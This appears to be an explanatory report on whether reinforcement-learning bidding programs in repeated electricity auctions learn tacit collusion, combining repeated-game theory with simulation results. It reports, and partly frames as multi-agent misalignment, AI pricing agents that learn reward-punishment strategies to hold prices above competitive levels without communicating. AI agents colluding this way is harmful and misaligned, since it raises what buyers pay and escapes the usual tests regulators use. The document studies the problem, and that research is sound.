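# Do Independent Learning Bidders in Repeated Electricity Auctions Come to Collude?

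## How power auctions work and what collusion in them would mean

A wholesale electricity market is an auction in which power plants, and increasingly batteries, sell electricity in bulk to retailers and large industrial users. The same few firms bid against each other every day, every hour or every five minutes, and more and more of them leave the bidding to software that forecasts prices and computes offers. Some of that software learns from its own results. In simulations of other markets, learning programs have ended up charging high prices without being told to and without communicating with each other. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, asked whether this could also happen in electricity markets. Answering that question first requires a benchmark to judge prices against, because electricity prices can rise far above the cost of production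 without collusion.

### From bids to a price

Each seller offers quantities of power and names the lowest price it will accept for each. The system operator, which keeps the grid in balance, accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until they cover demand. Only plants with accepted offers run. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, calls this economic dispatch. In Australia, a generator submits ten pairs of price and quantity, according to staff research by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC). It must set the prices by the night before, but it can move megawatts from one price to another until almost the moment of dispatch.

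The pricing rule determines what accepted sellers earn. In a uniform-price auction, they all receive the price of the most expensive accepted bid. If a nuclear plant bids €10 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a gas plant bids €80 and the operator needs both, both receive €80. Plants with low running costs can therefore be very profitable, while the plant that sets the price earns nothing beyond its running cost, according to Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing*. For a seller too small to influence the price, the sensible bid is its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. A higher bid wouldn't raise the price it receives, and would lose it a profitable sale if the price fell between its cost and its bid.

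In a pay-as-bid auction, each accepted seller receives its own bid. A seller that bids its marginal cost makes no profit, so each seller tries to guess the cut-off price and bid just under it. This can favour firms that forecast well, which is one of the objections to the format in *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025). Uniform pricing predominates in Europe, according to *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints* (2024), and Australia also uses it. England and Wales switched to pay-as-bid in March 2001, which the regulator hoped would make the market harder for large sellers to manipulate.

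Electricity demand hardly reacts to the hourly price, because most households and small businesses pay a fixed tariff. Hirth, Khanna and Ruhnau, in *How aggregate electricity demand responds to hourly wholesale price fluctuations*, estimate a short-term elasticity of about −0.05 for Germany, so a 10% rise in price lowers consumption by about half a per cent. They attribute this response to industrial consumers. In Swiss data for 2016 to 2023, Scarazzato (2025) finds a somewhat larger elasticity of −0.1, but all of the response comes from storage and power plants and none from end users.

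A power seller that the grid cannot do without could double its price and lose almost no sales, so auction rules have to cap the price. Australia's cap is 23,200 Australian dollars per MWh for the year from July 2026, according to the AEMC. *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026), from the EU energy regulators' agency ACER, sets a reference maximum of €4,000 per MWh for the auction that covers most of the continent. That maximum rises by €500, after a 28-day transition, if the price anywhere in the coupled area passes 70% of it in at least two trading periods, on at least two different days, within 30 days. Sellers who kept prices near the maximum would therefore raise it over time.

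Prices also differ between places when a power line is full, because the operator cannot bring in more cheap power from the far end and has to run a more expensive plant nearby. The locational marginal price is the cost of delivering one more megawatt-hour to a particular point on the grid. According to Penn State, it may be substantially higher in Washington than in Pittsburgh. US markets calculate prices this way, while Europe and Australia set one price for each zone or region. Under either system, a full line can split a national market with dozens of sellers into local markets with two or three.

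Power auctions repeat often. Most American power trading takes place a day ahead, and a real-time market makes adjustments every 5 to 15 minutes, according to FERC's *RTO in America*. European exchanges run one joint auction a day. According to ENTSO-E's *What is Single Day-Ahead Coupling?*, that auction moved from hourly to 15-minute periods in autumn 2025, so it now produces 96 prices per zone each day instead of 24. Australia went from 48 settlement periods a day to 288 in 2021. Sellers see the results and can react to them more often than in most industries.

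### Two generators and one hour of demand

A small example shows how sellers would bid without colluding. It is a special case of a model from *Designing Electricity Auctions* (Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord, 2004). Two generators each have 60 megawatts (MW) of capacity and a marginal cost of €20 per MWh. Each offers its whole capacity at one price, and the price cap is €100 per MWh. Demand does not depend on the price, and both sellers know the level of demand. The auction lasts one hour and is never repeated.

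If demand is 50 MW, either generator can serve all of it, and the higher bidder sells nothing. If both bid €60, they split the sales and earn €1,000 each, but a generator that bids €59 instead sells the whole 50 MW and earns €1,950. Undercutting is profitable in the same way at every price above cost. The only pair of bids at which neither seller can gain by changing its own bid alone is €20 and €20, which is their cost. Such a set of bids is called a one-shot Nash equilibrium, and here it coincides with the textbook competitive price.

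If demand is instead 100 MW, the lower bidder sells its full 60 MW and the operator must buy the remaining 40 MW from the other generator, whatever it charges. Each generator is now a pivotal supplier, meaning that demand can't be met without it. Bidding €20 each is no longer an equilibrium, because a generator that raises its bid to the €100 cap increases its profit from zero to 40 × €80 = €3,200. In a uniform-price auction, the stable outcome is that one generator bids the cap and sells 40 MW for a profit of €3,200, while the other bids low and sells 60 MW at the same €100 price for a profit of €4,800.

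The low bid must be low enough that the generator bidding the cap would not gain by undercutting it. If that generator did undercut, it would sell 60 MW at a price set by its rival's bid, *b*, and earn 60 × (*b* − 20). This is more than the €3,200 it earns at the cap only if *b* is above roughly €73. Any low bid up to about €73 therefore removes the incentive to undercut, and the price is €100 in every case. Buyers pay €10,000 for an hour of electricity that costs €2,000 to produce, and a cartel could not make them pay more. The model does not determine which generator gets the better-paid role of low bidder.

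The change between the regimes is abrupt. At 60 MW of demand the price is €20, but at 61 MW one generator is indispensable for a single megawatt and can sell it at the cap. Because the auction pays a uniform price, every generator that sells then receives €100.

Pay-as-bid reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With 100 MW of demand, the low bidder now wants to raise its bid to just under its rival's, and the rival wants to undercut in turn. They would undercut each other down to about €73, where being the low bidder earns no more than selling 40 MW at the cap. Then one of them would raise its bid back to €100. No fixed pair of bids is stable, so in equilibrium the sellers use mixed strategies, each drawing its bid at random, here from between €73 and €100. Each earns €3,200 on average, and buyers pay about €84 per MWh. Fabra and colleagues prove more generally that when demand is high,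 payments to sellers are lower under pay-as-bid than under a uniform price, but still above cost.

### Market power and collusion

At 100 MW, the two generators have market power, the ability of a seller to raise the price profitably by itself. One way a seller can use it alone is withholding, which means keeping capacity out of the market or pricing it too high for the operator to use.

This is why "supracompetitive" is ambiguous when applied to power prices. At 100 MW, a price of €100 is five times marginal cost, but it equals the one-shot Nash equilibrium, so collusion is not needed to explain it. In Australia, half-hourly prices reached 20,300 Australian dollars per MWh, the cap then in force, between April and June 2026. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) attributed that quarter's high prices to local market and network conditions, including which local plants were available. In their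 simulated grid, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found substantially higher markups once they enforced the limits of the power lines, and they warn that markups alone cannot show whether sellers were coordinating or merely well placed on the grid.

Collusion is the better explanation when the price is high even though the one-shot equilibrium price is low. In the example, the equilibrium price is low when demand is 50 MW. Suppose both generators bid €100 at that demand, and each sells 25 MW and earns €2,000. Either could earn €3,950 in that hour by bidding €99 instead, so something other than immediate profit must be keeping both bids at €100.

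Collusion can be explicit or tacit. Explicit collusion involves an agreement, which may be written, oral, or what the AEMC describes as a "meeting of the minds" between the parties. In tacit collusion, sellers make no agreement, and prices stay high because each seller expects its rivals to respond if it undercuts them. Sellers typically use a reward-punishment strategy, in which each keeps its price high while its rival does so, cuts it after a deviation, and later restores it. This strategy can't work in a single auction because there is no later round in which to respond. In a repeated auction, whether the threat is strong enough depends on how much the sellers value future profit and how well they can detect a deviation.

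Power markets have most of the features that economists associate with collusion. The AEMC lists an identical product, high barriers to entry, unresponsive demand, frequent interaction and extensive public data. It calculates that the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in Australia's main market in 2023. It also notes that forward contracts weaken the incentive to collude. A generator that has already sold its output at a fixed price gains little from a high spot price, at least until those contracts expire and it signs new ones at prices that reflect the higher spot market.

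In practice, coordinated bidding might be subtle. The AEMC gives the example of generators that each withhold a tenth of the volume in their seven cheapest price bands. If a rival defected, each would lose little, because it has put only a small part of its output at risk. But a large supplier acting alone can also profit from withholding this much, so the pattern in bidding data is a reason to investigate further but does not establish collusion.

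The line between explicit and tacit collusion may also blur for software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the usual test is whether the parties communicate, and that this is hard to apply to programs whose communication may look nothing like ours. They add that it may make little sense to say that simple trading programs intend to collude. That leaves behaviour to judge by, meaning what a program bids and how its bids change when a rival's do.

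### How a bidding program learns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have earned higher rewards. The program starts without a model of the market. Much of the research on pricing programs uses Q-learning, a simple variety that Watkins introduced in 1989.

Take one of the two generators, and let its program choose among markups of €0, €20, €40, €60 and €80 over its €20 cost. Before each auction the program has two facts, the level of demand and the last price. It keeps a table with a row for every such situation and a column for every markup. Each entry is a running estimate of the long-run profit from choosing that markup in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After every auction the program corrects one entry:

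$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

- *s* is the situation before the auction, say "demand 50 MW, last price €100", and *a* is the markup the program chose.
- *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the table entry for that pair.
- *r* is the profit the generator made in this auction.
- *s*′ is the situation that follows, and the "max" term is the best entry in its row, taken over every markup *a*′ available there.
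- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much profit in the next round counts relative to profit now.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, the share of the error that the program corrects at each step.

The bracket is the gap between the program's latest result and what its table predicted. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation of a platform and its sellers, uses α = 0.12 and γ = 0.90, and this example uses the same values. Suppose demand stays at 50 MW, both generators bid €100, and the entry for that bid and the best entry in the next row are both 15,000. The auction brings in €2,000. The bracket is then 2,000 + 0.90 × 15,000 − 15,000 = 500, and the entry rises by 0.12 × 500 = 60. If the pattern continues, the entry approaches 20,000, the discounted value of earning €2,000 forever.

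Undercutting to €80 brings €3,000 at once and leads to a new situation in which the last price was €80. The value of that situation depends on the rival. If the rival goes on bidding €100, the program can take the whole market at €80 every hour, which is worth 30,000, more than the 20,000 from staying at €100. If the rival's own table has come to favour low bids after a low price, the new situation is worth less. If its best entry is 5,000, for example, the entry for undercutting tends towards 3,000 + 4,500 = 7,500, and the program stays at €100. The two tables would then together produce a reward-punishment strategy that nobody wrote. This mechanism requires memory. A program whose situations leave out past prices cannot respond to a rival's undercutting, so a high price from such a program needs another explanation.

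Two programs will not necessarily arrive at such tables. Early on, the entries are mostly wrong, and a program that always picked its best-looking markup might never learn how the others perform. The programs therefore explore, which means deliberately trying actions that do not look best. In the simulation with the platform, each program starts by choosing at random a quarter of the time, and the share falls to 2% after roughly 5,000 rounds. But one program's experiments look like deviations to the other. A deeper problem is that the method suits an environment that is unknown but fixed. Here the environment includes a rival that is also learning, so what a program learned about a markup last week may no longer hold.

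Q-learning is also too slow for learning in a live market, according to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025). Rough arithmetic supports this for power auctions. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained their bidders, which use a more modern method, for 100,000 auctions under constant demand. That would take nearly a year with an auction every five minutes, and more than eleven years with one every hour. A firm that wants a trained bidder on its first day of trading will train it in a simulator.

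### Separate learning, joint training and rented software

The phrase "algorithms learned to collude" covers situations that differ in who trained what, and on whose information.

An independent learner is a program trained only on its own bids, its own profits and public market data. If two utilities each built a bidding program and told each other nothing, their programs would be independent learners. Only the auction would connect them, so if they reached a cartel price, there would be no meeting, message or shared file for an investigator to find.

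Training in a simulator often relaxes that separation. In the study by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, each generator has an "actor", which chooses bids from that generator's own history, and a "critic", which grades the actor during training and may use information about the whole market. After training, the actors bid separately, without the critics. Grading with market-wide information makes learning more stable, but it also builds into each bidding rule some knowledge that a real competitor would keep private. Such results show that separate bidders can sustain high prices once they have the right rules, but they are weaker evidence that separate firms would find those rules.

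The sharing can be subtler. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, pricing programs learned by playing one another in a simulated market and reached collusive prices there. Firms could then adopt the trained programs. Even if each program in such an exercise sees only its own profit, one designer has chosen the method, settings and opponent for both sides, and real rivals would make matching choices only by luck.

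Rivals' bids could also become coordinated if the firms rent an autobidder (commercial software that computes and submits bids) from the same company. An industry report cited by the AEMC counted 15 companies offering autonomous bidding in Australia in 2021. A vendor that serves two rivals may hold both clients' data or run one model for both. Coordination could then happen through the vendor, and neither bidder would need to learn to coordinate. Keeping the clients' data strictly separate would not fully remove the problem, because copies of one program tend to react alike. Hammond and colleagues observe that AI systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. A high price among clients of one vendor is therefore weak evidence of what independent learners would do.

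### Why safety researchers call it misalignment

Collusion between bidding programs interests AI safety researchers because it can happen without any program malfunctioning. Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of the person or firm it works for, and a program that maximises its owner's profit seems to meet that definition. Yet two such programs can leave buyers paying €5,000 for an hour of power that costs €1,000 to produce, as in the 50 MW example. Hammond and colleagues class collusion as one of three ways in which groups of AI systems fail, along with miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion the cooperation is itself the failure. Markets are the standard case, and it can happen even if no developer intended it. *Institutional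 AI* (2026) attributes such outcomes to agents that achieve the goals their designers gave them without regard for the welfare of the whole. Inspecting one program by itself may therefore reveal nothing wrong, a point that *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) both make about groups of agents in general. Calling such programs aligned goes slightly beyond the evidence, however. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that the studies it reviews, in which groups of agents behave worse than their members, never established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The same doubt applies to bidding programs, because if a power company wanted all the profit it could lawfully make and its program's bidding turned out to break the law, the program did not do quite what its owner asked.

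## What repeated-game theory predicts for power auctions

Economists study tacit collusion as a repeated game, in which the same sellers meet in the same auction repeatedly and can base each bid on earlier rounds. These models assume that sellers are fully rational and know each other's costs and strategies, whereas learning programs start out without this knowledge. The models are still useful because they show which high prices could last once sellers had somehow reached them.

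### When undercutting does not pay

The two generators again have 60 MW each and a cost of €20, the cap is €100, and demand is 50 MW in every round. If they share the market at the cap, each earns €2,000 per round. A generator that undercuts by a cent earns almost €4,000 in that round. Suppose both bid €100 until one of them undercuts, and €20 forever after.

Write δ for the discount factor, the quantity that appeared as γ in the Q-learning formula. A generator that keeps to the rule earns 2,000 + 2,000δ + 2,000δ² and so on, which adds up to 2,000/(1 − δ). One that undercuts earns €4,000 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the rule is at least as good if

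$$\frac{2000}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4000, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The threshold does not depend on the price. At €60, the shared profit and the gain from undercutting are both half as large, so the threshold is the same. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive this threshold in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* for any two sellers of an identical product with equal costs. With *n* such sellers, each gets only 1/*n* of the profit but could capture all of it by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*.

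The threat also has to be credible, meaning that sellers must want to carry it out. Here they do, because both offering €20 is the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The price war doesn't have to last forever. An undercutter gains €2,000 and then loses €2,000 in each round of low prices. One such round is never enough to deter undercutting, because the loss comes later than the gain. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of about 0.62 or higher. A rule that cuts prices for two rounds and then returns to €100 is called a reward-punishment strategy.

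Real power companies pass these tests easily if interest is their only reason to discount the future. At 10% a year, the discount factor from one daily auction to the next is about 0.9997, and the formula would allow more than 3,800 equal sellers to collude. Collusion among that many sellers is implausible, so if collusion is rare among power companies, impatience is unlikely to be the reason. The designer of a learning program sets its discount factor, and the value of 0.90 used earlier would allow ten sellers to collude.

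*Relational Collusion in the Colombian Electricity Market* calibrates the condition for a group of Colombian generators and finds that it held before a market reform and failed afterwards. It also reports that the firms' bids collapsed as soon as the reform was announced, before it took effect. This timing fits the theory well, because if sellers collude for the sake of future profits, news about those profits should be enough to end the collusion.

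### When demand needs both generators

At 100 MW of demand the comparison changes, because a generator still sells 40 MW even in a price war. Start with pay-as-bid. If both bid the cap, each sells 50 MW and earns €4,000. Undercutting raises sales to the full 60 MW and profit to €4,800. The punishment is a return to the random bids of the one-shot equilibrium, which earn each generator €3,200 on average. Collusion holds if

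$$\frac{4000}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4800 + \frac{3200\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which again gives} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Undercutting gains €800 once and costs €800 in every later round. Both the gain and the loss per round are smaller than at 50 MW, and in this example they shrink together as demand rises from 60 to 120 MW.

Under a uniform price with the same 100 MW, the generators need no punishment to keep the price at €100, because that is already the one-shot equilibrium price. Repetition can only change how they divide their joint profit of €8,000. In each round the low bidder earns €4,800 and the other earns €3,200, so each averages about €4,000 if they take turns bidding low. Neither has a reason to break this pattern, because each round's bids are an equilibrium of the one-shot auction.

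How much this difference costs buyers depends on how often demand is high. Fabra and colleagues consider two equal sellers facing demand that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and total capacity. Without collusion, average payments are a third lower under pay-as-bid than under uniform pricing. Uniform pricing would need about 40% spare capacity to bring payments down to the same level.

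Their result depends on sellers knowing demand when they bid. If one bid must apply for a whole day, through both low and high demand, the low bidder sometimes sets the price. It therefore wants to bid higher, which gives its rivals a reason to undercut it. In that case, if the sellers are equal, expected payments are the same under both rules.

### The bid that does not set the price

In a uniform-price auction, the low bidder loses nothing by bidding very low, and its rival then has no reason to undercut. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) shows that this also helps sellers in repeated auctions when they want a price above the one-shot equilibrium price.

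That case arises only if demand reacts to the price. Suppose demand is 90 MW at €100 and rises by 5 MW for every €10 that the price falls. The high bidder would rather set €90 than €100, because it would sell 35 MW instead of 30 and earn €2,450 instead of €2,400. A cartel would still prefer €100, so the sellers need some enforcement, but only enough to deter a gain of €50. If they alternate roles, the high bidder also expects the profitable low bid in the next round, so a discount factor of about 0.02 is enough to sustain €100.

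In a pay-as-bid auction with the same demand, colluding generators would both bid €100 and earn €3,600 each. Either could earn €4,800 by undercutting, so collusion needs a discount factor of at least about 0.51. Neither can deter undercutting by bidding very low, because it would be paid its own low bid. Fabra proves that the worst credible punishment is equally severe under both auction rules, so the difference in how easily they sustain collusion comes entirely from the gain from undercutting.

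Demand this responsive is unusual in electricity markets. At the German elasticity of −0.05, with total demand at 100 MW, a 10% price rise would reduce the high bidder's sales of 40 MW by only about half a megawatt, so it would bid at the price cap. Fabra assumed responsive demand because it made her argument harder to establish.

In her model, the two auctions are equivalent when a single generator can serve all demand, as at 50 MW. *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* (Dechenaux and Kovenock, 2007) shows that they are no longer equivalent once sellers can offer parts of their capacity at different prices, which most power auctions allow.

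Suppose each generator offers 24 MW at €20 and its other 36 MW at €100. The cheap blocks cover 48 MW, the last 2 MW come from the expensive ones, and each generator sells 25 MW at €100, as before. A generator that instead offers everything just below €100 still has its rival's 24 MW ahead of it, so it sells only 26 MW and gains about €80. To sell more, it would have to displace the rival's cheap block, and the price would then fall to €20. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion therefore drops from one half to about 0.04. Under pay-as-bid, the generators would lose most of their profit with these offers, because the cheap blocks would earn only €20.

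Sellers always have some incentive to break a high-price arrangement. Fabra and colleagues show that as long as each seller submits a finite number of price steps, the competitive price is the only equilibrium price at low demand in a single auction. A gain of €80 is enough to undo the arrangement among perfectly rational sellers who meet once, but a gain that small is a weak safeguard for low prices.

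Dechenaux and Kovenock also calculate thresholds for different numbers of equal sellers. In their example, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and any one seller could produce the whole monopoly quantity. These are the lowest discount factors at which the sellers can share the monopoly profit equally:

| Sellers | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price, with withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
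| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

### Sellers, costs and demand

Fewer sellers usually make collusion easier, as the table suggests, but this can fail when capacity is tight. If the two generators are split among six owners with 20 MW each, no owner is pivotal any longer at 100 MW of demand, because the other five can just cover it. The one-shot equilibrium price then falls to €20 under either rule.

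Yet if these six meet repeatedly in a pay-as-bid auction, they can keep the price at the cap with a discount factor of only one sixth, compared with one half for the two large generators. Each already sells 16.7 of its 20 MW, so it gains little by undercutting, and a price war would now eliminate its profit. Breaking up large generators therefore reduces market power, but its effect on collusion is less certain. Six owners would probably find it harder than two to agree on a price, although Ivaldi and colleagues note that economists have done little formal research on this.

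Inelastic demand mostly affects how much sellers can gain. It hardly changes the threshold in the 50 MW example, where the condition does not depend on the price, but a cartel facing inelastic demand would raise the price to the cap.

Unequal costs make collusion harder, because a low-cost seller has less to fear from a price war. Suppose one generator's cost is €20, the other's is €40, and demand is 50 MW. In a price war, the cheaper generator bids just under €40, serves the whole market and still earns €1,000 a round. It will share the market equally at €100 only if its discount factor is at least two thirds. If its rival's cost were €60, it would earn as much in the price war as in the cartel, and no discount factor below 1 would keep it colluding. Sellers can make collusion easier to sustain by giving the cheaper plant a larger share, though such a split is hard to agree on without talking.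 In the formula of Ivaldi and colleagues, a 57% share lowers the required discount factor from 0.67 to 0.57.

Unequal capacity works in a similar way. If one generator had 90 MW, the other had 30 MW, and demand were 100 MW, the threshold under pay-as-bid would be 0.75. The large generator has more spare capacity to undercut with, and its small rival can do little to punish it.

Daily swings in power demand also tend to hinder collusion. Undercutting is most profitable when demand peaks, while part of the punishment comes when demand is lower. If demand is randomly 40 MW or 60 MW, the threshold rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. If the two levels alternate predictably, it rises to about 0.56.

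These figures leave out hours when demand exceeds 60 MW, when generators paid a uniform price do not need to collude. Those hours may even help them collude at other times. A generator that undercuts at 50 MW could have to be the high bidder in every later 100 MW hour, earning €3,200 instead of an average of €4,000. The threat is credible because this outcome is an equilibrium of the one-shot auction.

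### Fast auctions and noisy signals

Frequent auctions let sellers retaliate sooner. Generators that meet every hour need an hourly discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain collusion. If they meet once a day, the formula of Ivaldi and colleagues puts the requirement at about 0.97 per hour, because the punishment is a day away. The relevant frequency is how often sellers can change their bids. Europe's move to 96 daily prices gave sellers more information but did not let them react faster, because a single daily auction still sets all 96. Australian generators can react within the day.

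To retaliate, a generator must also notice that a rival has undercut it. In the two-generator example this is easy, since a generator that sells nothing at 50 MW knows who took its sales. In a real market, wind, mild weather or a plant returning from repair could also reduce its sales or the price.

In Green and Porter's (1984) *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, sellers choose quantities and see only the market price, which also moves with random demand. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then produce at one-shot equilibrium levels for a fixed time before they return to restricting output.

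In this equilibrium no seller ever cheats. Each seller knows the others had no reason to overproduce, so a low price must mean weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if low prices went unpunished. Price wars are therefore a normal part of successful collusion in this model, and an observer could easily mistake an occasional price collapse for the failure of a cartel.

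In a version given by Ivaldi and colleagues, the noise makes collusion harder to sustain and less profitable. Suppose that wind farms supply all 50 MW in one hour in five, at random, and that a generator without sales cannot tell whether the wind or its rival took the demand. The minimum discount factor for collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.625. With a discount factor of 0.90, the generators need two hours of price war after every hour without sales, which reduces their discounted profit by about a quarter compared with what they would make if they could see the cause. If the wind took all the demand more than half of the time, they could not collude at all.

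When information is noisy, reacting faster can also make collusion harder. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two sellers of an identical product who choose quantities, receive a continuous stream of noisy information and can respond to it quickly. They prove that collusion is impossible under these conditions, even if the sellers can pay each other. The shorter the interval between decisions, the less each new signal reveals, so sellers who react to every signal start too many price wars by mistake.

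How far the impossibility result applies to a five-minute power market depends on what sellers can see. *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2023) lists high transparency and contact between the same firms in several markets among the features that make collusion more likely in power. Where the operator publishes each firm's bids soon after the auction, sellers have to guess much less about how their rivals bid, so the result applies less strongly than where they see only the price.

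### Which equilibrium sellers reach

A discount factor above the threshold makes a high price possible but does not guarantee it. At 50 MW and a discount factor of 0.90, the two generators could sustain a price of €100, €60 or €35. Bidding €20 in every round is also an equilibrium at any discount factor. Ivaldi and colleagues say of the theory that "so far it does not predict which of these equilibria will emerge".

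The models avoid this problem by assuming that sellers already share an understanding of what to do. Green and Porter concede that their sellers might arrive at a trigger price tacitly, but they think the scheme is complex enough that an explicit agreement is a more natural assumption. Rotating the low bid raises a similar difficulty because the sellers have to settle who goes first.

*Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* considers collusion without an agreement among bidders who see only who won earlier auctions and cannot discuss strategies. Lack of communication limits what impatient bidders can achieve, but sufficiently patient ones can overcome it. However, this result assumes rational bidders who understand the game they are in.

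An independent learner has a harder task, because it has to discover the game while its rival is still learning too. Simulations and theorems about learning algorithms are needed to determine whether particular programs manage this, but the thresholds still help interpret the results. If two programs with a discount factor of only 0.30 hold the price at €100 when demand is 50 MW and each offers its capacity at a single price, either could earn more by undercutting the other. The likelier explanation for the high price is then that they have not yet learned to do so.

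## Simulations of learning sellers in general markets

Experiments in simulated shops and advertising auctions raised the concern about learning sellers before anyone applied the best-known of these experiments to electricity markets. Programs set prices or bids many thousands of times, each adjusting to its own results, and researchers compare the prices the programs settle on with the one-shot Nash equilibrium. It is a better benchmark here than marginal cost because sellers of slightly different products earn a margin even when they compete.

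### Two sellers that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs compete to sell similar products, which each cost 1 to make. A seller that charges a little more than its rival loses some customers but not all, and if both products are expensive, some customers buy nothing. Both sellers charge about 1.47 in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, while a cartel would charge about 1.92.

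Each program chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, which ran from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the cartel price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its table had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each situation. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs began by choosing at random and gradually explored less. They had no prior information about demand or their rival.

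A run ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. With mid-range settings, runs took 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years of five-minute auctions.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used what they call the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller once learning has ended, π^N is the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and π^M is the profit if the sellers act as a cartel. In this market π^N is about 0.223 per round and π^M about 0.337. Across all settings, the profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the case the researchers examined most closely, it was 85%, so each seller earned about 0.32 per round.

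The profit gain is not always defined in power auctions. For the two generators at 50 MW, it is the share of the cartel profit that they earn, because their Nash profit is zero. At 100 MW under a uniform price, the one-shot Nash equilibrium already gives them the full cartel profit, so the denominator is zero and the profit gain is undefined.

Calvano and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. Once a run had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. They then let both programs act as they had learned to. In the next round, the rival cut its price, and the first program kept its own price low even though the rival had charged the high price in the previous round. After that, prices climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.

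From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the cheater's cut. Cheating reduced the cheater's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs went on to charge less than the cheater had. This further drop is the strongest sign that the programs had learned a reward-punishment strategy, because a system simply returning to its resting point after a disturbance would not produce it. The punishment was mild by the standards of the theory, since prices stayed well above the Nash level even during the price war.

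The controls support this reading. Programs without memory, and programs that placed no value on future profit, made only small gains. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut the profit gain to 16%. In theory, full collusion in this market requires a discount factor of about 0.40 if sellers punish forever, so the programs stopped colluding close to this theoretical threshold. In about half of the runs, each program's behaviour was an exact best response to the other's, and in the rest it was usually within half a per cent of a best response.

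Collusion weakened in less favourable markets but did not disappear:

| Change to the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost halved | 76% |
| Demand varies at random, moderately | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, strongly | 70% |
| A rival enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

The row on costs is mildly surprising because the programs colluded even though the gains went disproportionately to the less efficient seller, the opposite of the split that theory favours. Random entry weakened collusion the most, making punishments mild and undercutting profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

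The programs also learned strategies that were specific to their partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. A bidder trained in a simulator would therefore not collude successfully on its first day of trading, but it might learn to do so faster than an untrained one.

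### Sellers that move in turn

In that market both sellers change their prices at the same time. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning programs take turns, so that each responds to a price its rival can't change until the next round. The sellers' products are identical, as electricity is, and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Each program sets its price based only on its rival's current price. It needs no memory of earlier rounds because the current price directly shows whether the rival has undercut it.

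Klein first let the sellers choose among seven prices between 0 and 1. Production costs nothing, and a cartel would charge 0.5. After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in a collusive equilibrium by Klein's definition, which requires that profits exceed a competitive benchmark and that neither seller could do better against the other's strategy. The benchmark is a pattern of mutual undercutting that earns each seller about half of the cartel profit, whereas pricing at marginal cost would earn nothing. In 241 of the runs, the sellers earned the full cartel profit. When Klein forced one seller in these runs to undercut, the resulting price war cost it more than it had gained, and the cartel price returned after a few rounds.

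With 25 prices, however, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until the price was low, and then one of them jumped back up, restarting the cycle. Within a run, the same seller always made the jump. It lost profit by doing so, because its rival could undercut the new high price at once. Average profits nevertheless stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark.

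Power auctions allow much finer price steps than either version, and in this model finer steps would favour cycles over a steady high price. The number of prices mattered less when sellers moved simultaneously. Calvano and colleagues still measured a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices instead of 15.

### Why the auction format mattered

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) studied auctions rather than posted prices, with online advertising in mind. Two programs bid to buy an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Because the programs are buyers, collusion means low bids, whereas for generators it means high bids. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction. In either auction, the one-shot Nash equilibrium is for both programs to bid 0.95.

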